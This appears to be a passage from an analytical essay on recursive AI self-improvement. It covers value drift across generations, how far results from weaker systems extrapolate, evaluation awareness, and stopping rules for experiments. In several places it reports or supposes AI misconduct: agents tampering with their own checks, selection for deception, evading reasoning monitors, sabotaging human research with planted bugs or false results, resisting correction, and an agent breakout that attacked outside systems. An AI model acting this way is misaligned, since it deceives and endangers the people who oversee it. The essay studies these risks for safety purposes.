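An AI system that builds a successor can copy the scoring rule, because the rule is ordinary code. But the system's own learned goals are spread across billions of numbers, and neither people nor current AI systems know how to read the goals from those numbers. Salib therefore thinks the system would find it about as hard to align its successor as people find it to align the system.

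He gives a small real example of training that taught the wrong goal. Researchers trained a system to open locked chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. They then put the system in a world with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest. The mistake had been there all along, but the training world gave it no chance to show. (The planted values in the self-training loops described earlier moved for a different reason: the judge's choices pushed them.)

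The 61% figure assumes that failures are independent and permanent. Assuming independence could be too optimistic, since a single badly aligned system might deliberately corrupt all of its successors. But if Christiano is right that a corrigible designer would correct its own flaws in its successors, it could be too pessimistic to assume that failures are permanent.

Even a modest rate of repair makes a large difference. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of losing a value and, once it is lost, a 10% chance of restoring it. After 50 generations, the chance that the value is present has leveled off at about 91%, which is the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates, 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01). With a repair rate of only 1%, the chance after 50 generations is 68% and still falling toward 50%.

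So the argument depends on who makes the repairs. If the system repairs itself, the repair rate may collapse just when the loop needs repair, because a system that has lost honesty as a value has less reason to restore it. A system that has lost its disposition to accept correction may even resist. People who hold an unchanged copy of an early generation don't depend on the system's cooperation, and going back to the original program worked well in the permission experiments. But they still have to notice the fault and be able to replace the faulty system, and by definition nobody can rely on that at the danger level.

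### Selection for deception

Values can also change because people keep choosing systems with different values. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, adapts the mathematics of natural selection to this case. Biological mutations are mostly small and random, but an AI system might design a descendant with almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore imagines a branching tree of programs, each with fixed probabilities of designing various descendants. People can't change those probabilities, but they decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants. This amount is the program's fitness, and a program with twice the fitness leaves twice as many descendants.

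Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because a program could design a worse one, which designs a worse one still. To guarantee progress, Harris also assumes that fitness has a ceiling and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Locked copies can't be lost to bad redesign, so the fittest locked lines eventually outgrow everything else. Almost the whole population ends up near the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach.

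Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving the people who allocate the computing power. He assumes that a program can have any combination of the two, and that being deceptive makes it no better or worse at designing capable successors. Under these assumptions, selection produces programs that are as capable and as deceptive as the tree allows, because people reward work that only looks good as much as work that is good.

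Suppose honest programs have a fitness of 10, equally capable deceptive ones have a fitness of 11, and both kinds only copy themselves. If 1% of the programs are deceptive at the start, they make up less than 3% after ten generations, just over half after 49, and more than 99% after 100. A short experiment might therefore show little of this effect. But if a loop keeps only its top scorer each round, a deceptive program can take over in a single generation, as might have happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine with the agent that tampered with its own check.

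A program that habitually overstates its results can spread without planning to, if people tend to copy the programs whose results look best. This selection for overstatement should grow stronger as systems become more capable, because a weak system's false claims are too easy to see through to get it copied. A system near human level might write a misleading research report that a specialist would accept.

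Harris's remedy is to take human judgement out of the decision. If programs receive computing power for doing well on a clearly defined computational task, they gain nothing by charming or misleading a person. He concedes that they could still find ways to cheat the task. A test of capability also doesn't reward honesty, so programs selected this way might be honest or not, depending on which traits happen to go with high scores. Harris points out that if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, even a small chance of one can outweigh the good done by all the others.

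The model's simplicity is the main reason to doubt how far the result applies. Its programs don't communicate, and they never adjust their designs in response to one another or to what people do. In practice, deception may take effort and risk exposure. If evaluators catch it often enough and stop copying the systems responsible, deception lowers fitness, so selection works against it. This is a good argument for strict checking, although strict checking also selects for deception that evaluators miss. How reassuring this is depends on how good the evaluators are, and they may have very little time.

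### More research than people can check

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much text a fully automated laboratory might produce. He assumes 10,000 AI researchers that each write 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. (A token is a word or part of one, and he counts each token as one word.) A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would average less than 100 million words a day, so the laboratory would produce roughly 10,000 times as much as they could read. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, and the number of AI researchers grows with it, the ratio will reach about a million by September 2030.

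The exact figures hardly matter. Even 100 AI researchers would produce about a hundred times what the thousand people could read.

A fair objection is that nobody reads everything in a human laboratory either. Directors read reports, look closely at surprising results and trust their staff with the rest. Much of what an AI researcher writes would be routine or lead nowhere, and other AI systems could sort through it. Google DeepMind has proposed a hierarchy of monitors in which those that need little compute pass doubtful cases up to more capable ones. Current models also write out much of their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. The shortages that might slow compounding would also help here. Lermen assumes there are enough chips for all 10,000 AI researchers to run their experiments, and if there aren't, the researchers will have less to report.

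Lermen's answer is that human directors have some reason to trust their staff. An AI monitor is useful only if it is reliable and aligned, and alignment research has not yet shown how to build one. A model's written reasoning can also leave out what matters. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, about 1% of transcripts mentioned that the model might be in a test, but probes of its internal activity found signs that it had recognised the test in about 29%. Such recognition weakens the evidence from the test, though it isn't misbehaviour, and when Anthropic suppressed it, the model behaved modestly worse. An automated researcher seeking efficiency might also design successors that don't reason in words at all, leaving no written reasoning to monitor.

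Studies of other kinds of automation have found that people check a system less carefully once it has been right for a while. An automated laboratory would probably be right for long stretches, and its work would be harder to spot-check than most.

Lermen's other argument is that automation will speed up work on capability more than work on alignment. Capability has clear scores. Researchers can check whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid, and a model can't fake a high score on problems whose answers are known to the researchers but well hidden from the model. They can train AI systems on such problems and measure the improvement. They have no comparable score for whether a model is honest when nobody is watching, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. Some alignment questions aren't even clear enough to test, such as what a system should do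 when two people with authority over it give it conflicting orders in an emergency.

Some alignment problems can also be scored, and AI systems can make progress on them, as Anthropic's agents did on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Researchers can probably find ways to score more of alignment. Until they do, a loop that selects by score will mostly select for capability. Harris's remedy of objective tests protects evaluators from flattery and lies, but often nobody knows how to test objectively for the traits we most want to preserve.

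### Whether a system would want to improve itself

All of this takes for granted that the system goes along with the loop. Salib thinks a system with goals of its own often wouldn't. A more capable successor with different goals could threaten its maker for the same reasons that it could threaten people: it might take the resources its maker needs, or get rid of it as a rival. A system that understood this would have good reason not to build a successor until it knew how to control the successor's goals. (Salib writes of AI systems "fearing" improvement, but he means only that they would act as if they did.)

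What happens depends on the order in which a system gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib works through the six possible orders.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the system does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
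| Improve, recognise, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves as far as it can | High |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves as far as it can, once it is able to | High |

He considers the first order by far the most likely, because it runs from the easiest ability to the hardest. Most people can understand why a powerful machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous, and in 2024 GPT-4 could already explain the argument. Few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI systems gain these abilities in the same order, they will recognise the danger before they can act on it, and progress should level off at roughly human ability, at least if the systems have any influence over it. People would then have some time to solve alignment before AI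 advances further.

The orders in which alignment comes first look the most dangerous, but Salib finds some comfort in them. He argues that they are likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI, in which case people should be able to solve alignment soon.

In a self-design experiment, however, people start the loop and tell the system what to do. Its reluctance matters only if it can refuse, and developers train their models to be helpful. Claude has shown no such reluctance when Anthropic asks it to speed up the training of a small model. This doesn't refute Salib, because the small model is no threat to Claude, and his argument concerns systems that pursue goals of their own. He excludes AI tools that lack any picture of their own goals, and he accepts that people could use these tools to improve AI or push ahead to superhuman systems themselves. But the orderly pause he predicts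 requires a system that has its own reasons to pause and can act on them against its developers' instructions, so developers would have lost some control before they benefited from its caution.

Salib suggests that such systems might stop people from building anything more capable by corrupting their data, planting bugs in their code or producing false results that lead to dead ends. He counts this as a possible protection for humanity, but it would mislead anyone running a capability series. The gains would shrink from one generation to the next, as they do when a loop runs out of improvements, and the researchers would record a gain ratio below 1. Yet the system might be able to do much better and be waiting until it could make a successor that shared its goals.

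## How far results from weaker systems can be extrapolated

A capability series is worth running only if researchers can learn something about stronger systems from weaker ones. Extrapolation can go wrong in two ways. The trend may continue, but researchers may misjudge its slope from a few noisy measurements. Or the trend may end because a stronger system faces conditions that no weaker system faced. More measurements will correct a misjudged slope, but they can easily miss a change that occurs only in systems stronger than those tested.

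Salib's cautious system would end a trend in this way once it understood the danger of building a successor.

### Misjudging the slope

Take again a self-design experiment whose first generation gains 10 points, with the danger level 60 points above the start. Three nearby values of the gain ratio lead to very different outcomes:

| Gain ratio (k) | Total gain after 3 generations | Total gain after 10 generations | Passes the danger level |
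|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24.4 | 44.6 | Never |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | In the 9th generation |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | In the 5th generation |

When k is close to 1 and researchers fit it to the starting score and the scores after the first three generations, the uncertainty in k is roughly the error in one score divided by the first gain. An error of 3 points leaves k uncertain by about ±0.3, a range that includes every value of k in the table. Ten generations of scores would clearly distinguish a k of 0.9 from a k of 1.1, but by then both systems would have passed the danger level.

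Running the same experiment nine times would cut the random error to a third, leaving k uncertain by only about 0.1. This is practical with weak systems, but it won't help if k itself changes as the systems improve.

### Time horizons

The best-known trend in AI capability has the same problem on a larger scale. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, usually in much less time.

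METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt every task several times. It then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's January 2026 update used more tasks and put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 320 minutes. The growth rate depended heavily on which models went into the fit. A working month is about 167 hours, or five more doublings, and the three fits give very different dates for it:

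| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time from 320 minutes to 167 hours | Date, counting from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 440 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 197 days | About 976 days | July 2028 |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which widens the range to 335–1,156 days.

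All of these dates depend on extrapolating far beyond what the tasks could measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the other lengths were estimates. In May 2026, METR warned on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's March 2026 review of its own method shows how easily a figure near the limit can change. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, although it sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When the reviewer changed all those failures to successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. The better record on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

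METR has since added longer tasks in a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that METR found models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

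This allows a rough check on the January trends. Going from 320 minutes to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, and the three fits would have predicted reaching 40 hours in August 2026, December 2026 and June 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so the fit to the newest models was closest, and the fit to the whole period since 2019 was about nine months late. The comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks in between and "about a working week" is vague. Still, extrapolation worked fairly well over most of a year.

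The slope of this trend is less uncertain than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double and the growth rate stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace it would move a forecast date by about four months. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the slope, but the reanalysis lacked the data to test this.

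A tenfold increase in the human time a task takes also doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons grew from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than a year later, and part of that growth may come from models crossing the range where difficulty barely rises. That can't be the only reason for rapid growth if horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months at the length of a working week.

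### From test tasks to research

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, but other work can be very different. A METR note from January 2026 reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is just as wide for AI research. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, based on data the companies published. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

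A constant gap would only delay the forecast, by about 18 months at the recent pace, because a factor of 33 is five doublings. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would imply.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same kind of data more hopefully. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both accounts can be right, because success declines slowly as tasks get longer. An agent can complete nearly half of three-hour tasks and still fail one in five 15-minute tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so an overall average would depend on how much of each kind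 the researchers delegated.

There is no comparable trend for judgement yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports results from tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system needs these abilities, among others, to be near human level, so models may not be able to direct research by the date they can do a month of well-specified programming.

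### A trend that AI itself speeds up

A trend can also change because the AI systems it measures begin to speed up AI development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for this effect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they estimated the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's own index of test results. By that estimate, extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half the progress made since October 2025. The researchers attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this figure is very uncertain.

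The evidence is hard to judge from outside. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important parts, saying they could help competitors. METR says the earlier period may have been unusually slow and the index covers tasks that are easy to check. It is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

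Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described evidence that "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She has also called for far more and better evidence, which is sensible because the forecast compounds a poorly measured feedback effect. METR found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but its view of these obstacles, which could also break the trend by slowing progress, changed several times during the study.

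### Before and after a system could take over

None of this uncertainty about capability settles how a stronger system would behave. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide AI development at the point where a system, or a group of systems, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to align the system before that point, and the alignment has to hold after it. They can test freely only before it, because a failed test afterwards would leave nobody to learn the lesson. (The danger level probably comes somewhat earlier, since a system might escape control before it could kill everyone.)

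As a system becomes more capable, its options change as well as its abilities. Suppose you were thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and first tried him out as the pretend dictator of a town. He might behave well because the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out. You would learn little from the trial about what he would do with an army.

Researchers could give a weaker system a fake opportunity to take over and train it not to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that believes the fake is real differs from one that would recognize it as fake. A system that has only been told about a weapon also differs from one that has built it and understands it in detail. Researchers might instead study the system's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how the system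 thinks, and only the dangerous case would fully test that theory. Self-design makes this harder, because researchers can apply what they learn about one generation's internals to its successors only if they also know how those internals change.

A long record of success doesn't guarantee that a result will extrapolate. Newton's mechanics passed an enormous number of tests before physicists learned that it fails at speeds near that of light. The warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try under conditions they couldn't reproduce, as the designers of space probes have done, but those engineers had strong theories to work from. They think AI researchers have no such theories and should stop developing more capable systems.

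Cotra makes a related argument in the *Appendices* to her essay on AI takeover, on the blog Cold Takes. She imagines aliens who learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years. They want to know whether the humans will conquer them, but they can experiment only on mice. They would probably do better to reason from what they already know about the world than to extrapolate from the mice.

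She calls the comparison deliberately extreme and thinks small models can teach us much more than mice could teach the aliens. She was also writing in the days of GPT-3, when models lacked the awareness to work out what their trainers were rewarding and do that instead of what the trainers wanted. Her test for reassuring evidence is still useful. Researchers would show that a model can recognize, say, the color red, then reward it for approaching red objects and correctly predict in advance that it would learn to approach purple ones instead. Doing this repeatedly across many subjects would show that they understand how what a model learns departs from what training rewards, which a model's good behavior in a test does not show.

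### Why a good safety result can mislead

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety were like car safety, where a crash test is a decent guide to a real crash, and he names four obstacles to this.

If a change in training leads to fewer discovered lies, the system may have become more honest, better at lying, or better at judging when it would be caught. This is called the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed clean for years because he hid his doping well.

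In the King Lear problem, the good behaviour is real but depends on who is in charge. Two of Lear's daughters flattered him while he was dividing his kingdom and turned on him once they had it. Volkswagen's cars controlled their emissions only in the laboratory, and regulators caught this partly by testing them on the road. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI system, because it would mean giving the system a real opportunity to seize power.

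The lab mice problem is that today's systems may be too weak to show the behaviour that matters. Karnofsky expected this to ease as models improved, and it has. For example, one coding agent removed the markers its own check relied on, which gave researchers a real case of cheating to examine. Karnofsky worried that by the time suitable systems existed, companies would be racing ahead with them.

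The last problem is the first contact problem. Systems far more capable than people might coordinate with one another or alter their own internals to mislead anyone inspecting them. Methods that worked on human-like systems could then fail without any visible sign.

Results from a small model can fail to carry over to a large one even when neither model is deceptive. An AI researcher might propose an adjustment to a large model's internal concepts that makes it better at research. A small model that never formed those concepts would show neither gain nor harm from the adjustment, so developers would learn nothing about its safety from the usual precaution of trying it on a small model first. They could reject every method whose benefit appears only at large scale, but they might give up some of the biggest improvements. Or they could try the method once on a large model and prevent the resulting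 model from designing anything, which would test the method but not show what happens over several generations.

### Models that recognise tests

The Armstrong problem has become easier to observe. Anthropic's probes of Claude Mythos Preview found signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, far more often than the model mentioned it in its transcripts. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews OpenAI's safety report on a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising that they were tests. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that the similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

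He may be right, but the scores alone can't settle it. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at some fixed rate. With made-up figures for three successive models, the measurements could look like this:

| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour when the model sees no test | Misbehaviour researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 60% | 15% | 6% |
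| 90% | 20% | 2% |

The real problem doubles while the measured problem falls by three quarters, so a smooth trend line through the last column would wrongly suggest improvement.

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Researchers can estimate how much recognition changes a model's behaviour by suppressing the recognition and testing again. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model's behaviour became only modestly worse. The estimate is only as reliable as the tools that detect and suppress recognition, and those tools also have to keep working on the next model.

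### Small steps and repeated correction

Many researchers expect capability to rise in steps rather than in a single leap from safe systems to deadly ones. Each prediction would then only have to extend to slightly more capable systems, and people could correct their mistakes before the next step. The Newtonian example partly supports this view. An object's momentum exceeds the value from Newton's formula by only 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light and by 15% at half the speed of light, so someone who raised the speed gradually would see the theory begin to fail.

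Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is the fullest statement of this approach. Its author doubts that anyone will understand alignment deeply before AI systems reach the level of human experts, and so proposes trial and error with many safeguards. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model to be helpful and honest, and audit it during training with several methods, such as examining its internals and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release, and return it to training if they find a serious warning sign.

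The author is betting that developers will reach a model with no warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and that such a model will very probably be aligned. No single check has to be reliable. If each of six checks missed 30% of misaligned models, and their failures were independent, only 0.07% of them would pass all six. The author thinks a model at this level would find it extremely hard to hide its intentions from every check, including those that read its internals.

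Evaluation awareness weakens the case for treating the checks as independent. If three of the six checks depend on behaviour in tests, a model that recognises tests could pass all three. That would leave only the other three, which together would miss 2.7%, about 37 times the rate for six independent checks.

The author acknowledges that every time developers find a problem, change the training and test again, they select a little for models that the tests can't catch. How much this matters depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose the checks miss 1% of misaligned models. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 1% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one attempt in 20 does, the figure is 16%. A long series of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the model that finally passes, even if the repairs didn't make it better at evading the checks.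 The author thinks developers might safely repeat this cycle thousands of times with excellent and varied checks, but that a handful of rounds could be too many with two or three checks and bad luck.

Warning signs can also be ambiguous, because ordinary and deliberate mistakes may look the same. Each new attempt might mean throwing away an expensive training run, and companies under competitive pressure may not want to pay for that. If researchers deliberately build a misaligned model and fail to get it past the checks, the result is only indirect evidence, since they can't try every kind of misaligned model. The author accepts that taking this approach largely means giving up on highly confident arguments for safety.

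The proposal is also meant for systems that don't reason much better than people. Beyond that point, the author expects existing training methods to work less well and the systems to find ways around the checks that no human tester thought of. The author hopes that human-level systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. The proposal therefore covers the range in which self-design starts to become dangerous, but not the systems that a successful self-design experiment might produce. It also requires a stop after every generation that is long enough for audits and perhaps a new training run. Most of the proposal's benefit would be lost if the loop kept going while people examined earlier versions.

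Small steps in capability don't guarantee small steps in behaviour, either. For example, a system might try to escape only if it put its chance of success above 50%. If that estimate started at 10% and rose by 5 percentage points with each generation, the original system and its first eight successors would not try to escape, but the ninth, at 55%, would. Researchers who tracked only behaviour would get no warning, while those who could read the system's estimate would see the attempt coming. This is why so much of the bumpers proposal depends on checks that look inside the model.

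### Which quantities extrapolate

Performance on well-specified tasks extrapolates best, at least for a year or so, because there are many measurements, programs can do the scoring, and stronger models face the same kind of task as weaker ones. The growth rate is more trustworthy than the level, and recent models are a better guide to that rate than old ones. Forecasts for real research need wide margins because test tasks differ from everyday work, and forecasts of judgement rest on very little data.

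The gain ratio is harder to extrapolate. Researchers need many repeated runs to estimate it, and the feedback that determines it may strengthen as systems take over more of the research. A value below 1 in a weak system is good evidence about that system and closely related systems.

How far behavioural results can be extrapolated depends largely on whether a stronger system would have a reason or an opportunity to act differently. A model's rate of unintentional coding errors should change fairly smoothly, because the model gains nothing by making more of them when nobody is watching. Sabotage, deception and resistance to shutdown are harder to extrapolate, because a capable system could avoid them in tests and use them when they would succeed. It is also hard to extrapolate whether values survive many generations, because short loops in weak systems leave out the strategic behaviour that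 might protect or corrupt those values.

Researchers can estimate when systems will reach a given test score, but they can't tell from weaker systems which score marks the danger level. The danger level depends on what a system could do against people trying to stop it, and on how well those people had prepared.

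## Where a series of experiments should stop

Nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous, so researchers who run a capability series have to choose a stopping point they can observe. They should choose it before the series begins, because a team with a promising result will easily find reasons to run one more generation. The stopping point could be a capability score, the pace of progress, the removal of human decisions from the loop, a set number of generations, or a warning sign such as deception.

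### Scores and pace

A capability score is the easiest stopping point to specify. A team might agree to stop when a system completes 70% of a set of research tasks, and outsiders could check whether the system had reached that score. But the rule has to cover the whole agent, not just the underlying model, because the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score with no change to its model.

A low score can also mislead, because a system with a reason to avoid the halt point, or to avoid building a successor, could fail tasks on purpose, and the team would take the score as permission to continue. Capability can be hard to measure even without deception. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI finds it harder than it used to be to determine exactly how capable a model is.

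A series of experiments could stop when progress reaches a set pace, such as twice its earlier rate. This rule would halt the series if improvements began to compound, without anyone having to guess what level of capability is dangerous. But it would never halt a series that progressed at a steady rate, however far it went.

The pace of progress also takes a long time to measure. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed since October 2025 came out in November 2026. A company that had promised to stop at twice the earlier rate would have carried on for about a year before it had that figure, and made progress that would have taken nearly two years at the old rate. Even then, it couldn't have been sure it had reached its limit, because the true rate could have been well below or well above double.

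A speed limit gives people time to examine each system, but it doesn't set a point at which the series stops. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. The figures depend on one forecasting model's assumptions, but the reason for them is fairly general.

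### Human decisions

A team could instead stop when the system takes over decisions that people used to make, such as which problem to study, whether to start a training run, or which successor to keep. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also find that AI laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research is automated, so outsiders might not know if one of them had passed this stopping point.

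This halt point applies at any level of capability, which is useful but makes it too broad. Taken literally, it would have prohibited Stroganov's harmless prompt-writing runs. It needs a minimum capability threshold or an exemption for experiments that people can easily undo.

A stopping rule has to permit ordinary use of AI in AI research. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Iron Makes Iron*, supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight. But he worries that fear of self-improvement will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease. People can move from ordinary use to AI control by handing over one decision at a time, without any single step looking like the moment to stop.

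### Counting generations

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of generations. Nobody has to measure anything, and a deceptive system can't change the count by performing badly.

The rule is most useful against errors that accumulate. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving the system's values, the chance that they survive is 95% after five handovers and 94% after six, so a team that would accept a 5% risk of losing those values should stop after five. The right number also depends on who controls the evaluator. Harvard law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain points out in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that each system might be asked to refine the definition of "better". Its descendants could then be quite different after only a few generations.

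Generations have no standard size, so a team could stay within a limit on their number by putting a year's worth of changes into one generation. It could also restart the count by calling the last system of one series the first system of the next. An honest count would include all of a system's ancestors.

In four imaginary runs, the danger level is 60 points above the start. One team stops once it has gained 40 points, another when the gain ratio exceeds 1.2, and a third after four generations. The table gives the total gain at which each team stops.

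| Gains | Stop at 40 points | Stop at a gain ratio above 1.2 | Stop after four generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then a tenth less each time | 41 | Never; passes the danger level in the 9th generation | 34 |
| 10, then a tenth more each time | 46 | Never; passes the danger level in the 5th generation | 46 |
| 10, then half as much again each time | 48 | 25 | 81, too late |
| 10, 10, 10, 45 | 75, too late | 75, too late | 75, too late |

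A team that stopped at whichever of the three rules it reached first would stay below the danger level in the first three runs. In the last run it would still stop too late, because it can apply the rules only to a system that already exists.

### Warning signs

Scores and counts don't show when a team is losing control, so the team could agree to stop if a system deceives its members or if one of the team's measurements stops working.

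Deception is a good reason to stop, but people have to notice it first. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* recounts an incident in which more than 1,200 AI agents broke out of a developer's test environment, coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems. No agent alerted a researcher. The developer found out only after one of the targets, another AI company, had begun to track the attack. This was a clear warning sign, but a rule to stop at such signs would not have halted the attack while it was happening, because the developer didn't know about it.

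If a team finds a sign of deception, it would be safer to end the series, or at least go back to a generation from before the problem began, than to train the deception away and resume. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Training the deception away might therefore remove only the evidence of it.

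Researchers can notice a broken measurement more easily than a successful lie, and they can define in advance what counts as broken. For example, they could count a test as broken once models reach the top score or recognise it as a test more than 20% of the time. But stopping whenever a test breaks could end a series very early. METR's original tasks are already too short to measure the strongest models reliably, and Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of recognising tests more than 20% of the time. Applied strictly, either rule would have stopped work on models that their makers have since surpassed.

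This kind of halt need not be permanent. METR responded to its problem by adding longer tasks. A team could do the same and resume once it had shown that the new measurement worked on its existing systems. Until then, it shouldn't build a stronger system, because it couldn't measure how much stronger that system was.

### How wide the margin has to be

To work out how far below the danger level a team must stop, consider the last generation it allows. The team measures each system and stops when the score reaches the halt point, H. Suppose a system scores just under H, so the team lets it build a successor. Because of measurement error, e, the system's real capability could be as high as H + e. The successor could then be better by J, the largest jump that one generation can make, which would take it to H + e + J. To keep that within the danger level, D, the team needs

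H ≤ D − J − e

The safety margin is therefore at least J + e.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how large the margin should be. The largest jump from one record-setting model to the next was 6.1 points, from OpenAI's o1-mini to o1. Scores also change by up to a point when Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, re-estimates them. The margin should therefore be about 7 points (6.1 + 1), which is half a year of progress at the recent rate of about 14 points a year. If the danger level were 180 on this index (an invented figure), the series should stop at about 173.

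This margin is probably too small for self-design. The record gain of 6.1 points came from companies developing models in the usual way, and a loop with a gain ratio above 1 would eventually exceed it. If one generation could gain 50% more than the record, J would be 9.2 and the margin would be about 10 points. At twice the pace, a 7-point margin would also last only three months instead of half a year.

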